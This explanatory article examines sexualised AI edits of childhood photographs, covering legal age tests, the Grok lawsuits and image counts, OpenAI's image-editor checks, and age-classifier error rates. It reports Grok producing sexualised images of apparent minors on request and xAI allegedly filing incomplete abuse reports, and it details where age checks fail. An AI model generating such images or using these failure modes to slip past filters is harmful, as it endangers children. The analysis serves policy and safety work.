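US companies must report suspected CSAM to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that passes reports to the police. Jane Doe 4's lawyers, Lieff Cabraser, say xAI's report about her contained the original photograph but none of the AI images, and left out the internet address that could have helped locate the user. If so, investigators received a lawful picture of a clothed child but not the edited images that showed a crime. xAI didn't respond to a request for comment.

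The suit's class definition seems to have changed because Jane Doe 4 joined. Fortune (2026) described the original class as people who are minors or were minors when the sexual images of them were created. Jane Doe 4 fits neither description, since IBTimes UK places the edits after Musk's denial in January 2026, when she was already an adult. The amended class consists of people in the United States whose "real images as minors" were used to make sexually explicit content. This definition depends on the person's age in the source photograph, much like the second half of the federal definition of an identifiable minor. It could also include St. Clair, if her altered photograph was explicit enough.

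One of Jane Doe 4's claims may still be open to challenge because she was an adult when the photograph was edited. Masha's Law, a federal statute that lets victims of child sexual exploitation sue for damages, covers a person who "while a minor, was a victim" of certain crimes. The company could argue that nobody committed a crime against her while she was a minor, since the photograph was innocent and the edits came years later. Her lawyers could reply that the crime involves an identifiable minor, and that she counts as one under federal law because the photograph shows her at 11. Her lawyers' reading fits the definition better, but the company's is closer to the ordinary meaning of the words.

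The amended complaint was filed in the Northern District of California, and no reported ruling has yet decided her claims. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake* reports that a separate class action there includes a woman who alleges her father used Grok on images of her as a minor. Grok's maker asked the judge to pause that case or move it to Texas. He appears to have refused both requests in late September, judging by Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

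### Whose age should count

#### Age today

The best argument for using a woman's age today is that the person harmed by the edit is now an adult, so there is no child to rescue. She can decide whether to complain, sue or speak publicly, as St. Clair has done under her own name. On this view, the edit wrongs her in the same way as a fake made from a recent photograph, and the law on non-consensual intimate images should cover both.

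But a rule based on the subject's current age would remove protection from every childhood photograph on their 18th birthday. An offender could keep a picture of a 17-year-old and wait until she turned 18 to edit it. In the Tatum photograph, the oldest girl would have lost protection years before the youngest, although Tatum altered all five together in one picture. Two identical edits of the same school portrait would also have different legal status if one man made his the day before the girl's 18th birthday and another made his the day after.

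#### Age in the source photograph

In these cases, viewers see a particular child in a sexual image, and the woman's age in the source photograph is both fixed and consistent with what they see. Jane Doe 4 said in a statement that her stepfather had used Grok "to steal my childhood". Her complaint is partly about what he did to her as she was at 11, which an ordinary fake of her as an adult would not have done.

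The drawback is that photographs can be hard to date. This hardly matters if the girl pictured is 11, but a pupil in her last year of high school may already be 18 when the school year starts.

An edit that sexualises a woman's childhood photograph can still harm her, because people who see the image will connect it with her. This helps answer another fair question, which is why the law should punish someone for sexualising a child who, in a sense, no longer exists. The courts that upheld convictions for altered photographs relied heavily on harm to the child's reputation and emotions. Neither kind of harm has to end at 18, and the women in the Tatum photograph were adults when they found out about it.

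#### Apparent age

If each edit left the girl looking like a child, a test of apparent age would also catch most of these pictures without anyone having to identify her. A moderator who sees a sexual image of a girl who looks about 11 doesn't need to know her current age, and shouldn't hesitate to act even if someone proves she is now in her 20s.

The test would still make mistakes, especially with large collections. Foitos and colleagues' figures imply that human viewers mistake an 11-year-old for an adult roughly one time in twenty. A classifier with the same error rate would miss about 350 of 7,000 images. But its mistakes would probably cluster, because all the images show the same person. It might catch nearly all of them, or miss a whole batch in which the edit made her look older.

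The best reason to treat these images as CSAM is the person's age in the source photograph, but apparent age is the easiest to check. A platform can use apparent age to block an image quickly, and age in the source photograph to catch images that check misses. The person's age today helps decide who can bring a complaint, but the fact that they are now an adult shouldn't excuse the edit.

### A childhood photograph edited to look adult

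Suppose the editor takes the photograph of the woman at 14 and ages her throughout, producing a sexual image in which she looks 27. This goes further than putting a girl's face on an adult body, because nothing childlike remains. The picture might be indistinguishable from one based on a recent photograph.

An adult whose childhood photograph was edited still seems to meet the federal definition of an identifiable minor, even if the editor made her look a few years older, because the definition does not depend on apparent age.

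But the reasons behind the rule are much weaker here. Anyone who sees the picture sees an adult. It harms the woman's reputation as any fake of her as an adult would, and she might never know which photograph the editor used. A court could reasonably doubt that the First Amendment exception for child pornography extends this far. British law would probably not treat the picture as an indecent pseudo-photograph of a child, because it conveys the impression of an adult.

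The current age of the person in the photograph matters in this variant. If she is still 14 when somebody makes the edit, classmates can recognise her, and a child has to deal with a sexual image of herself, however old she looks in it. That is a strong reason to treat the image as child abuse material. If she is 27 when the edit is made, the wrong is closer to a violation of an adult's consent. The same source photograph and the same result can therefore deserve different treatment depending on when the edit took place.

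A tool that checks only its finished picture would miss this variant, because the evidence is in the upload.

### Which removal services would accept the image

A woman who finds such an edit online could turn to one of three services, each with its own age rule. NCMEC runs Take It Down, which is separate from the Take It Down Act. SWGfL, a British charity, runs StopNCII. Both services create a digital fingerprint of an image on the user's device and send only the fingerprint to participating platforms, which look for matches. With Report Remove, the young person reports the image itself, and IWF analysts assess it.

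Take the woman of 27 again, with a nude edit made today from the photograph of her at 14:

- Take It Down is for nude or sexually explicit images "taken before you were 18". It doesn't require the user to be under 18 now. It should accept her, although the wording assumes an ordinary photograph. The source photograph was taken before she was 18, but the nude image didn't exist until this year.
- StopNCII is for adults, and for images that show them at 18 or over. She meets the first condition but not the second, at least if her age in the image means her age in the source photograph.
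- Report Remove is for under-18s in the UK. She is too old, even though a girl of 17 could report an edit of the same kind. In Britain she could still report the picture to the IWF's public hotline, where analysts would go mainly by how old she looks.

Take It Down is therefore the right choice, but she could easily choose StopNCII by mistake. Neither service looks at the image, so both rely on her answers. If she thinks of the edit as an image of herself at 27, she might go to StopNCII, and a sexual image of a 14-year-old could end up on a list meant for adults. Both services could prevent this by asking how old she was in the original photograph.

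The fingerprint system would help Jane Doe 4 much less, because she would need a copy of each of the 7,000 files. Investigators who have seized an offender's devices could fingerprint a collection that size far more easily.

She could also send platforms a removal request under the Take It Down Act, whatever her age, though probably not for a bikini edit like the one St. Clair reportedly describes.

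### Can she consent?

A 27-year-old woman might want a sexual edit of her own photograph from age 14, or agree to let a partner make one. With her consent, the edit probably wouldn't violate the Take It Down Act. Her consent would not make it legal under the federal child pornography statute, which depends on her age in the source photograph, or under British law if the result looks like a child.

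There is a decent argument that she should be free to decide, because it is her face and her past, and the law lets adults publish painful or sexual accounts of their own childhoods. The American rulings on altered photographs apply with much less force here, since they were about protecting children from humiliation and emotional harm, and a woman who makes the picture herself and shows it to nobody suffers neither. If a prosecutor charged her, she would have a better constitutional argument than the defendants in those cases had.

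If she put her face from the old photograph on a sexual picture of herself at 27, she might even have a statutory defence. The only person engaged in the sexual conduct would be a real adult, so the adult-performer defence, read literally, could cover her, at least if she kept the picture to herself.

The case against recognising consent is stronger once anyone else has the picture. A stranger who receives it sees a realistic sexual image of a 14-year-old and can't tell that the girl in the photograph is now an adult who agreed to the edit. Her consent also doesn't protect other children, who might be harmed if such images encourage abuse. An adult already can't legally authorise the circulation of genuine abuse images from her own childhood, and a convincing edit would look much the same to anyone who came across it.

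Consent would also be hard to verify. Jane Doe 4's stepfather had a family photograph and, by her account, her trust. A man in his position could pressure a young woman to agree, or falsely claim that she had. Adult pornography carries the same risk, and the law accepts consent there, so this problem isn't decisive on its own. But a company whose tool receives only the uploaded image has little reason to take the risk.

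One person also cannot consent for everyone in a picture. The woman who posted the first-day-of-school photograph agreed, at most, to let people see it. Even if she had wanted an edit of herself, she could not have consented for the other four people in it.

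## Grok: sexualised images counted by apparent age

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of X had Grok turn photographs of real people into sexualised images, which the chatbot's account posted publicly. Researchers soon estimated how many of the images showed children. They had no dates of birth, so they judged age by appearance. Their estimates may therefore include adults who looked like minors and omit minors who looked older.

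### From the first edits to the restrictions

xAI introduced a "spicy" mode for adult content on Grok's website in August 2025, and requests to undress people on X grew through December, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European non-profit. Interest exploded on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from that date, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

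On 8 January, X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users. About a week later, it said the account would no longer make "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". That rule applies to real people of any age, so applying it doesn't require estimating whether someone in a photograph is 17 or 19. AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January.

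The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual content in private as of 22 January, when Conger and colleagues published their article.

### The estimate of 23,000 images

The best-known estimate is that Grok made about 23,000 sexualised images appearing to show children in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. It comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit that Musk had unsuccessfully sued over earlier research on X.

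The CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million. An OpenAI model scored each one for how likely it was to be sexualised, be photorealistic and show a minor, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026). People then checked the images flagged as showing a child, to confirm that the person "appeared to clearly be under the age of 18". A table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* shows that this left 101 images, or 0.5% of the sample, which the CCDH scaled up to 23,338.

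Each of the 101 images therefore represents about 231 on X. If the sample was random, sampling error alone gives a 95% range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 images. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* converted the estimate to one sexualised image of a child every 41 seconds. The arithmetic is right, but it makes a projection from 101 images sound like a direct measurement.

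Mistakes about age are harder to quantify. The reviewers looked only at images the model had flagged, so they could remove its false alarms but not find the children it had missed. Viewers often take 17-year-olds for adults, and reviewers who wanted clear cases would reject even more of them. For both reasons, the CCDH probably undercounted older teenagers.

The CCDH's count of children may also include some adults. The sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, nearly all of people the CCDH did not class as children. Wrongly accepting one in 130 of those as a clear minor would have added about 100 images to the count. The manual check probably kept the error rate well below that, but a reviewer who sees only Grok's output can't tell whether it has made a 25-year-old look 14.

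The CCDH didn't examine the source photographs or the users' requests, according to an Independent article on the study carried by Newswav. It therefore couldn't tell how many of the 101 images were edits of real people rather than images of invented ones. The 23,000 images may also show fewer than 23,000 children, since one photograph can be edited many times, as Jane Doe 4's allegedly was.

The CCDH's definition of "sexualised" was also broad. It included revealing clothing, such as underwear and swimwear, as well as sexual positions, so some of the images may be lawful in the United States even if they show real minors. The CCDH reported all the sexualised images of children it found to the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF). On 15 January, 29% of them were still publicly accessible on X.

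### AI Forensics' sample

In *Grok Unleashed*, AI Forensics' first report on the subject, Bouchaud (2026) used a different set of 20,000 images, which Grok had generated between 25 December and 1 January. The collection had no content filter, but Bouchaud doesn't describe it as random and warns against generalising from it. Google's Gemini model estimated the apparent age of the people shown.

Gemini classified 2% of the images, or about 400, as showing people who appeared to be 18 or younger. This figure is not directly comparable with the CCDH's 0.5% because it includes people who were fully dressed. A footnote in the later policy brief describes the group as "not necessarily in minimal attire". The threshold also includes people who look exactly 18 and would legally be adults, although the brief describes the group as "under 18".

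Bouchaud then checked these images by hand and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal clothing, some apparently very young. That is 0.15% of the sample, less than a third of the CCDH's rate. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the two studies measured different things. Most of Bouchaud's images predate the surge that followed Musk's post, and the CCDH also counted sexual positions and didn't limit its count to girls.

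The women in Bouchaud's sample had a median apparent age of 22.5, close to the threshold of 18. Based on Foitos and colleagues' figures, about one viewer in seven would mistake a woman whose actual age was 22.5 for a minor. A model that estimated ages slightly too high or too low could therefore misclassify many images as showing adults or minors.

| Count | Sample | Who judged age | Threshold | Result |
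|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 20,000 random images, 29 December to 8 January | OpenAI model, then people | Clearly under 18 | 101 sexualised images (0.5%) |
| Bouchaud | 20,000 images, 25 December to 1 January | Gemini, then a manual check | 18 or younger | About 400 images of any kind (2%), 30 in minimal clothing (0.15%) |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images, 1 to 7 January | Nobody | None | At least 41% sexualised images of women |

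The last study did not count children. One AI model identified images containing women and another classified whether they were sexual, so a 16-year-old girl who looked like an adult could have been counted as a woman. Two other widely quoted rates do not account for age either. Indicator reports that the detection company Copyleaks found roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it observed on 31 December. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* gives a rate of nearly 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying requests an hour in early January.

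### "Naked" and "underage"

On 14 January, Musk denied knowing of any "naked underage images". According to Tom's Guide's *I’m not aware of it*, he added that Grok makes images only when users ask and refuses anything illegal, because it follows the laws of the country or state concerned. The CCDH's estimate, published eight days later, could be accurate without contradicting him, though it seems to contradict him.

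"Naked" is much narrower than "sexualised". Bouchaud's 30 images mostly showed bikinis or see-through clothes, and the published accounts of the CCDH study don't include the number of its 101 images that showed nudity. All 101 could be sexualised edits of real 14-year-olds without any nudity. News reports blurred the difference, as when Firstpost's *Musk claims he was unaware X chatbot Grok generated explicit images* (2026), a Reuters story, paraphrased "naked" as "explicit".

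"Underage" is also ambiguous. If Musk meant actual age, neither count can disprove his claim, because neither measured actual age. That defence is weak when the person looks four, because people don't ordinarily mistake an adult for a toddler. It would hold only if Grok had made an adult look younger or invented the child.

Grok's account had also posted an apology for sexualising two girls aged 12 to 16 in an image on 28 December. The apology is poor evidence of their ages. In *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*, Hendrix (2026) notes that a chatbot's statements about its own conduct are usually unreliable. The four-year range also looks like a guess from the picture.

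The evidence from Grok's app and website is harder to reconcile with Musk's statement, because users could make fully nude images there. People had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13, according to the IWF, as reported by Indicator. A researcher reviewed 800 archived links to material from Grok's image generator and judged that just under 10% appeared to include CSAM. *Class Action Complaint* (Martin, Chalos, Sugar and colleagues, 2026) cites that review on behalf of three Tennessee teenagers who are suing xAI. These ages are probably apparent too, and the archived links aren't a random sample of what Grok produced.

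Musk suggested that "adversarial hacking" might sometimes make Grok do something unexpected. AI Forensics found that X users did not need to hack Grok, because it complied with straightforward requests. Musk also said that Grok obeys local law, but this would not have prevented every image in the counts, since some of the swimwear edits may have been lawful.

### xAI's instructions on "teenage" and "girl"

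In November 2025, xAI published instructions for Grok 4 on GitHub. The complaint quotes them as telling the model to assume good intent and stating that "'teenage' or 'girl' does not necessarily imply underage". It also quotes a separate safety instruction to avoid creating or distributing CSAM, including fictional depictions.

The first instruction is correct about English usage, since many people call adult women girls and "teenage" covers 18 and 19. But the word also covers the five years from 13 to 17, so a model that treats it as compatible with adulthood unless something else suggests otherwise will often be wrong.

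xAI placed few limits on adult material, so presuming that someone is an adult removes most of the remaining protection. Hendrix reports that a separate class action quotes another of the company's published instructions as placing "no restrictions on adult sexual content" beyond its stated policies.

The user's words may be the only information about an invented character's age until the picture exists, but a photograph of a real person may contradict what the user claims. The passages quoted in the complaint concern how to interpret a request. They don't show how Grok assessed uploaded photographs or whether the same instructions governed its edits on X.

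The complaint argues that no age rule could have worked, because a model that can sexualise adults can't be prevented from doing the same to minors. That goes further than the evidence, since a filter can block some attempts, though not every one involving an older teenager.

### The Tennessee teenagers' suit

Three teenagers sued xAI in federal court in California on 16 March 2026. Two were still minors, and the third, Jane Doe 1, was a minor at the time of the alleged events. They allege that a person Jane Doe 1 knew and trusted made nude images from ordinary photographs of them, then traded the images of her on Telegram for sexual material showing other minors. Police arrested him in late December 2025. A Discord server he had created held images and videos of at least 18 other girls.

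The case is only loosely connected to what happened on X. KIOS's *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, an NPR report, states that he used an unnamed app, which the plaintiffs say ran on xAI's model, rather than X or the Grok chatbot. The Spokesman-Review's *Teens allege Musk’s Grok chatbot made sexual images of them as minors* reports their lawyers' claim that outside experts helped them trace the images to Grok. If the plaintiffs prove this, Grok had generated naked images of real minors by the time Musk made his statement, whether or not he knew.

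Even when a victim's identity is known, it can be unclear whether she was a minor in a particular photograph. According to the complaint, the edits of Jane Doe 1 date from between 28 July and 6 December 2025, and the source photographs include a family picture from August 2024 and one from a school dance in September 2025. She knew she was a minor in three of the photographs, but the complaint doesn't give her birthday. An edit of the dance photograph would show an identifiable minor only if she was still under 18 at the dance.

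The proposed class also depends on age in the source photograph. The original complaint covers anyone who had "real images of themselves as minors" altered, which is broader than Fortune's description. Jane Doe 4 could have been part of that class months before she joined the case.

Even with proof of age, the images must show sexually explicit conduct to meet the federal definition. The lawyers argue that the fully nude images qualify because the software posed the girls in a sexual way that didn't fit the original settings. They leave a partly nude image of Jane Doe 1 out of that claim, presumably because it falls outside the definition. The complaint also cites the CCDH's estimate but gives the sample as 200,000 images, ten times its real size.

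The amended complaint that added Jane Doe 4 in July also added Jane Doe 5. A classmate's adult relative allegedly used a photograph from her eighth-grade graduation, when she was 14. The complaint also named a second defendant, Stability AI, whose Stable Diffusion models allegedly underlie many nudify apps. No reported ruling has yet decided the plaintiffs' claims.

In Tennessee, a search of the suspect's phone helped police connect the images to particular girls. Investigators elsewhere may depend on reports from xAI. Lieff Cabraser, one of the plaintiffs' law firms, says the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children found by early 2026 that police could not act on 90% of these reports because xAI had left out user information.

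### The regulators' inquiries

French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January 2026. On 12 January, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened another, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. California's attorney general began an inquiry on 14 January, and the European Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 26 January. That month, 35 US attorneys general also wrote to xAI demanding further action. None of these steps established that Grok had sexualised a child.

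The European Commission may not need to establish anyone's age. Its case falls under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to children. The Commission can examine whether X prepared properly for Grok's image editing without deciding whether a particular girl was 17 or 19. But according to AI Forensics, the Act didn't cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could make the most explicit images.

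Apparent age could matter more to Ofcom, because the CCDH's reviewers judged their 101 images much as a court would under the British impression test. But a court would also have to find each image indecent, and some of the swimwear pictures might not be.

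## How OpenAI's image editor checks uploads and outputs

The researchers who counted Grok's images had only the finished pictures, so they had to judge age by appearance. A company that runs an image editor also has the source photograph and the user's request. OpenAI's system cards, which are public documents about its models' risks and safeguards, describe how its editor checks all three. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) covers the editor launched in March 2025, its *System Card* (2026) covers ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April 2026, and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) covers the version released that September.

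### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user uploads the photograph of the woman, now 27, at age 14 and asks for a sexual edit. In Images 2.5, a language model first checks the request against OpenAI's policies, before the image model starts work, and refuses it if it breaks them. This check can stop an openly sexual request about a real person without any information about age. It has an age to consider only if the user mentions one, such as how old she was in the photograph or how young she should look, and the user may be mistaken or lying.

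The second check examines the uploaded image. In 2025, OpenAI compared every upload with digital fingerprints of known CSAM, using a tool from Thorn, a child safety organisation. It rejected confirmed matches, reported them to NCMEC and banned the user's account. A match requires no age estimate, because someone has already identified the picture as CSAM. An innocent photograph of a clothed girl wouldn't match, so OpenAI also used a classifier to predict whether an upload showed a minor. The classifier could detect that the girl looks about 14, which is a reasonable guide to her age in the photograph, but not that she is 27 today.

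The Images 2.5 card describes a check that analyzes the uploaded image and the request together and is meant to spot malicious edits. A photograph of an adult and a request to make someone look younger, for instance for a film flashback, may each be harmless. Together, they could reveal that a user wants a sexual image of an adult who looks like a child. The check could therefore detect a conflict between actual and apparent age before the edited image is generated, though OpenAI doesn't mention such conflicts. The Images 2.0 system already checked both text and images, but its card doesn't describe analyzing them together.

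Last, a safety model examines the finished picture before the user sees it. It can detect only the apparent age in the result.

The checks on the upload and the result would see different things in the four edits from the first section:

| The edit | Does the upload look like a minor? | Does the result look like a minor? |
|---|---|---|
| Sexualises the photograph from age 14, leaving her looks alone | Yes | Yes |
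| Puts the face from that photograph on an adult-looking body | Yes | Perhaps not |
| Sexualises a recent photograph and makes her look like a child | No | Yes |
| Sexualises a recent photograph, leaving her looks alone | No | No |

Neither check alone can reliably catch both the girl's face on an adult-looking body and the de-aged picture, but the two together should catch both if the age estimates are right.

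A wrong age estimate doesn't necessarily let a sexual image through, because OpenAI also aims to block erotic images and sexual deepfakes of adults. But age still matters because US law requires the company to report suspected CSAM. Age can also determine whether a user may make an innocent edit.

### The rules on children and public figures

When the editor launched in March 2025, OpenAI did not let users edit any uploaded photorealistic images of children. A parent couldn't add a party hat to a picture of a six-year-old, and the woman of 27 couldn't have restored her own school portrait. This rule heavily restricted ordinary users, but it meant the system didn't have to decide whether a particular edit of a child was sexual. It also made the person's current age irrelevant, so the rule worked for childhood photographs of people who are now adults.

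OpenAI said it would consider whether it could safely allow such edits later. Neither 2026 card mentions the ban, so they don't show whether it still applies.

Under the rule, users could still create realistic pictures of invented children, subject to OpenAI's other policies. The rule didn't cover edits to make an adult in a photograph look younger. Protection against sexual edits of that kind came from the other checks.

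OpenAI had a separate rule for public figures, because its model could often depict a famous person from a text request alone. It allowed pictures of adult public figures, who could opt out, but sought to block photorealistic images of those "who are minors". Read literally, the rule depends on the public figure's actual age today, so it would cover a 12-year-old actor but not a 30-year-old singer shown at nine. The bans on erotic content and sexual images of minors would still apply to a sexual picture of the singer at that age. The addendum doesn't explain how the system would know a public figure's age.

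OpenAI set its upload classifier to label borderline cases as children, whereas xAI instructed Grok 4 not to assume that a "teenage" person or a "girl" was underage. Although xAI's instructions applied to the wording of requests rather than to photographs, OpenAI's choice is safer for both, because a mistaken approval can produce a sexual image of a child, while a mistaken refusal only denies a user one picture. X later banned Grok images of real people in revealing clothing, which avoids the need to judge age in those cases.

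### What the 2026 tests measured

To test Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote requests designed to produce images that broke its rules, on subjects including sex and violence. In the ordinary "instant" mode, the model generated 3,112 images, and an automated grader judged 685 of them to be violations. The checks on the request and the image together caught 658 of the 685, or 96.1%.

Of the 685 violations, the image check caught 598 and the request check caught 529. Used alone, the request check would have let through 156, or more than a fifth. The image check caught 129 of those, and both checks missed the other 27.

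In "thinking" mode, where the model reasons and can search the web before it makes a picture, the checks caught 406 of 464 violations, or 87.5%. This was a smaller share than in the other mode, but the model also produced far fewer violations. In both modes, slightly under 0.9% of all images were violations that every check missed.

The Images 2.5 card reports that with the model OpenAI calls Sunburst, 0.52% of adversarial sexual requests ended with the system showing an unsafe image. The rate was 1.04% for a second model, Flare, and 2.07% for the older Images 2.0. These percentages fit a test of 193 requests, in which case Sunburst showed one unsafe image, Flare two and Images 2.0 four. OpenAI notes that neither model's difference from Images 2.0 was statistically significant.

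Neither card gives separate results for minors, or for edits where a person's actual and apparent ages conflict. A system that did well on adults and badly on 16-year-olds could still score well in the sexual category. Some edits of real people may not be in that category, because OpenAI puts "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in a miscellaneous group with religious satire and attempts to defeat the safeguards. Sunburst's failure rate for that group was 1.64%.

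According to both cards, OpenAI runs several sets of tests on higher-risk categories involving minors. The company may have good reasons to keep the test material private, but it could publish an overall error rate, and perhaps one for older teenagers, without helping offenders much.

### The upload classifier's results

The three documents contain figures on age only for the 2025 upload classifier. It labels an image as showing a photorealistic child, a photorealistic adult or no photorealistic person. OpenAI designed it to choose "child" if an image contains a child and an adult. It should therefore label a group portrait like the one in the Tatum case "child" if any of the girls looks under 18.

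OpenAI tested the classifier on almost 4,000 images, including 1,113 of photorealistic children and 919 of photorealistic adults. It identified 97% of the images of photorealistic children and missed about 33. When it labelled an image as showing a child, it was correct 80% of the time. The rest of those images showed adults or weren't photorealistic.

The classifier recognised only 77.6% of the 919 adults as adults. It must have labelled nearly all of the other 206 or so as children, because it failed to detect only about 1% of photorealistic people of any age. At launch, about one in five adults in the test would therefore have been unable to edit their own photograph.

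The 97% figure is encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't give the children's ages. If 100 of the 1,113 were 17 and all 33 misses were among them, the classifier would have missed a third of the 17-year-olds and still scored 97% overall.

### How an age classifier works

A developer trains an age classifier on many photographs labelled with people's ages, adjusting the model until its answers come close to the labels, and then applies it to new faces. Some classifiers give only a yes or no, while others estimate an age in years, which a company compares with a threshold. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and found no evidence that the yes-or-no kind did better.

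A classifier that estimates actual age also partly measures apparent age. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) tested a model on photographs labeled with both people's actual ages and the ages viewers guessed. The model's estimates differed from the actual ages by 4.75 years on average, and from the guessed ages by 4.22 years.

These averages are mean absolute errors, which count an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size equally. If a classifier takes three 17-year-olds for 15, 17 and 22, its errors are two, zero and five years. The mean is only 2.3 years, even though the classifier has taken one of the three for an adult. Hanaoka and colleagues therefore advise against using mean error to judge an age check.

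A better measure is the false positive rate, which NIST (2026) defines as the share of people below the legal age whose estimated age reaches the threshold. The false negative rate is the share of people above the legal age whose estimated age falls below the threshold. A company can reduce false positives by setting its threshold above 18. The difference is its safety margin, so a threshold of 25 gives a margin of seven years.

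For example, take a classifier with a mean error of three years, close to the middle of the range NIST found for people aged 18 to 24. If its errors follow a bell curve centred on a person's actual age, it would treat people as adults at these rates:

| Actual age | Treated as an adult with a threshold of 18 | Treated as an adult with a threshold of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14% | 0.2% |
| 17 | 40% | 2% |
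| 21 | 79% | 14% |
| 30 | Nearly 100% | 91% |

Moving the threshold from 18 to 25 protects most of the 17-year-olds whom the classifier would otherwise have missed, but it also turns away most 21-year-olds. A shop can ask a young-looking customer for identification, but an image editor can't easily do this for someone in a photograph, who may not know about the edit. The editor therefore usually refuses when the person's estimated age falls within the safety margin.

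Refusing to edit a photo of an adult who looks young matters only if the edit would otherwise be acceptable. A company that bans sexual edits of everyone can set a high age threshold for deciding which blocked images a person should review as possible CSAM, with little effect on ordinary users. If the company also bans all edits of children, as OpenAI did, the same threshold would stop many adults from making harmless edits, such as brightening a holiday photo.

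### How classifiers perform near 18

Real classifiers do worse than the bell-curve example. Hanaoka and colleagues report results for 33 algorithms in their August 2025 edition. With a threshold of 25 and photographs from US immigration offices, the best algorithm misclassified 1.9% of 17-year-olds as 25 or older, and the worst misclassified 52.2%. The median was 7.8%, about four times the figure in the example.

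One likely reason is that age estimates at this age tend to be too high. The 2026 study of age fraud detection found that its model, tested on several collections of face photographs, overestimated young people's ages and underestimated older people's. On one dataset, the average error ranged from 3.3 years too old for the youngest people to 4.8 years too young for the oldest. These errors almost cancelled out across the whole dataset, so a developer who looked only at the overall average would have seen almost no bias.

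The ages of very young children are much easier to estimate. In NIST's tests on visa photographs from Mexico, the most accurate algorithm was off by about four months for babies under one, compared with 3.5 years for people aged 30. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026), a review of age checks, concludes that accuracy tends to be poorest for teenagers and young adults. In the worst cases, a typical 17-year-old could pass for over 20 or for 13. Developers also struggle to get enough test photographs of children near the legal age thresholds, according to *Facial Age Estimation* (2025).

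A higher age threshold lets fewer minors through but turns away more adults. An algorithm from the company Regula estimated that 2.4% of 17-year-olds were 25 or over, but only 0.5% were 28 or over. Raising the threshold from 25 to 28 would also increase the share of adults turned away from 12.6% to 19%. That calculation gives every age from 18 to 71 equal weight, so a service whose users mostly upload pictures of people in their twenties would turn away a much larger share.

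#### Sex and skin tone

NIST's results are worse for girls, who are the victims in most of the cases described so far. Of the 33 algorithms, 30 mistook girls aged 14 to 17 for 25 or over more often than boys of the same age. The latest algorithm from the British company Yoti did so for 5.6% of girls and 0.8% of boys. An average for both sexes would therefore understate the risk for girls.

NIST does not measure skin tone. Hanaoka and colleagues argue that software can't recover it reliably from a photograph, because lighting and camera settings affect the colour, and that an algorithm may react to many other features of a face. They use region of birth as a rough proxy for ethnicity instead. One algorithm from the company Innovatrics classified 22% of 17-year-old girls born in West Africa as 25 or over, but 2% of those born in Eastern Europe. The disparity is serious, but these figures don't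 show how much of it is due to skin tone.

Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that by May 2026 the newest algorithms had lower average errors and smaller differences between groups. The lowest false positive rate with a threshold of 25 was then 1.7%, but the article doesn't specify the age group, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 2025 results.

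Classifiers can also mistake adults for children. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) found that both models it tested assigned children's age ranges to some adults with Down syndrome, including people in their thirties. A bigger safety margin could make an editor keep refusing these adults' ordinary photographs.

### Edited and generated faces

NIST's main tests use genuine photographs from visa offices, immigration interviews, border posts and police stations, so they give no error rate for a de-aged singer or for a girl's face on an adult's body. NIST also found that age estimates can change a lot when a face has hardly changed. It ran the algorithms on 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself daily since 2000. Estimates for consecutive pictures differed by one to three years on average, depending on the algorithm, although he had usually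 aged by a day. In a one-minute video of another man, the estimates changed when he talked, smiled or frowned.

Image quality also affects age estimates. An algorithm from the company Jumio judged 8.8% of girls aged 14 to 17 to be 25 or over in the immigration-office photographs, but 42.9% in webcam pictures from border crossings. Many uploads to an image editor are probably more like the webcam pictures, which are often poorly lit and show faces at an angle.

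OpenAI doesn't specify which parts of an image its classifier uses. A classifier that examines only the face would have helped with the Almendralejo pictures because it would have ignored the naked bodies, but it would miss an edit that made only an adult's body look childlike.

Knowing that a picture is an edit would help a platform judge whether to trust how old the person in it looks. OpenAI attaches metadata about an image's origin to the output of Images 2.5 and embeds SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind. A platform that finds either mark on a sexual image of someone who looks nine has a reason to ignore a claim that she is an adult who looks young. But the marks don't record how old she was in the source photograph, and pictures from other companies' tools may carry no mark.

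## Recognising a person to learn their actual age

The age classifier in the earlier worked example would mistake about 30% of 16-year-olds for adults. If a system identifies the boy in a photograph as a particular actor who is 16, it can refuse a sexual edit however old he looks. But it has to identify the right person, and if that person is now an adult, it also needs the date the photograph was taken.

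### Four ways to learn who is pictured

The simplest clue to a person's actual age is a name in the request. If a user asks for a picture of a famous actress by name, the system can look up her age without analysing a face. But people who upload a photograph may not name the person in it, and any name they give may be false or shared by thousands of people.

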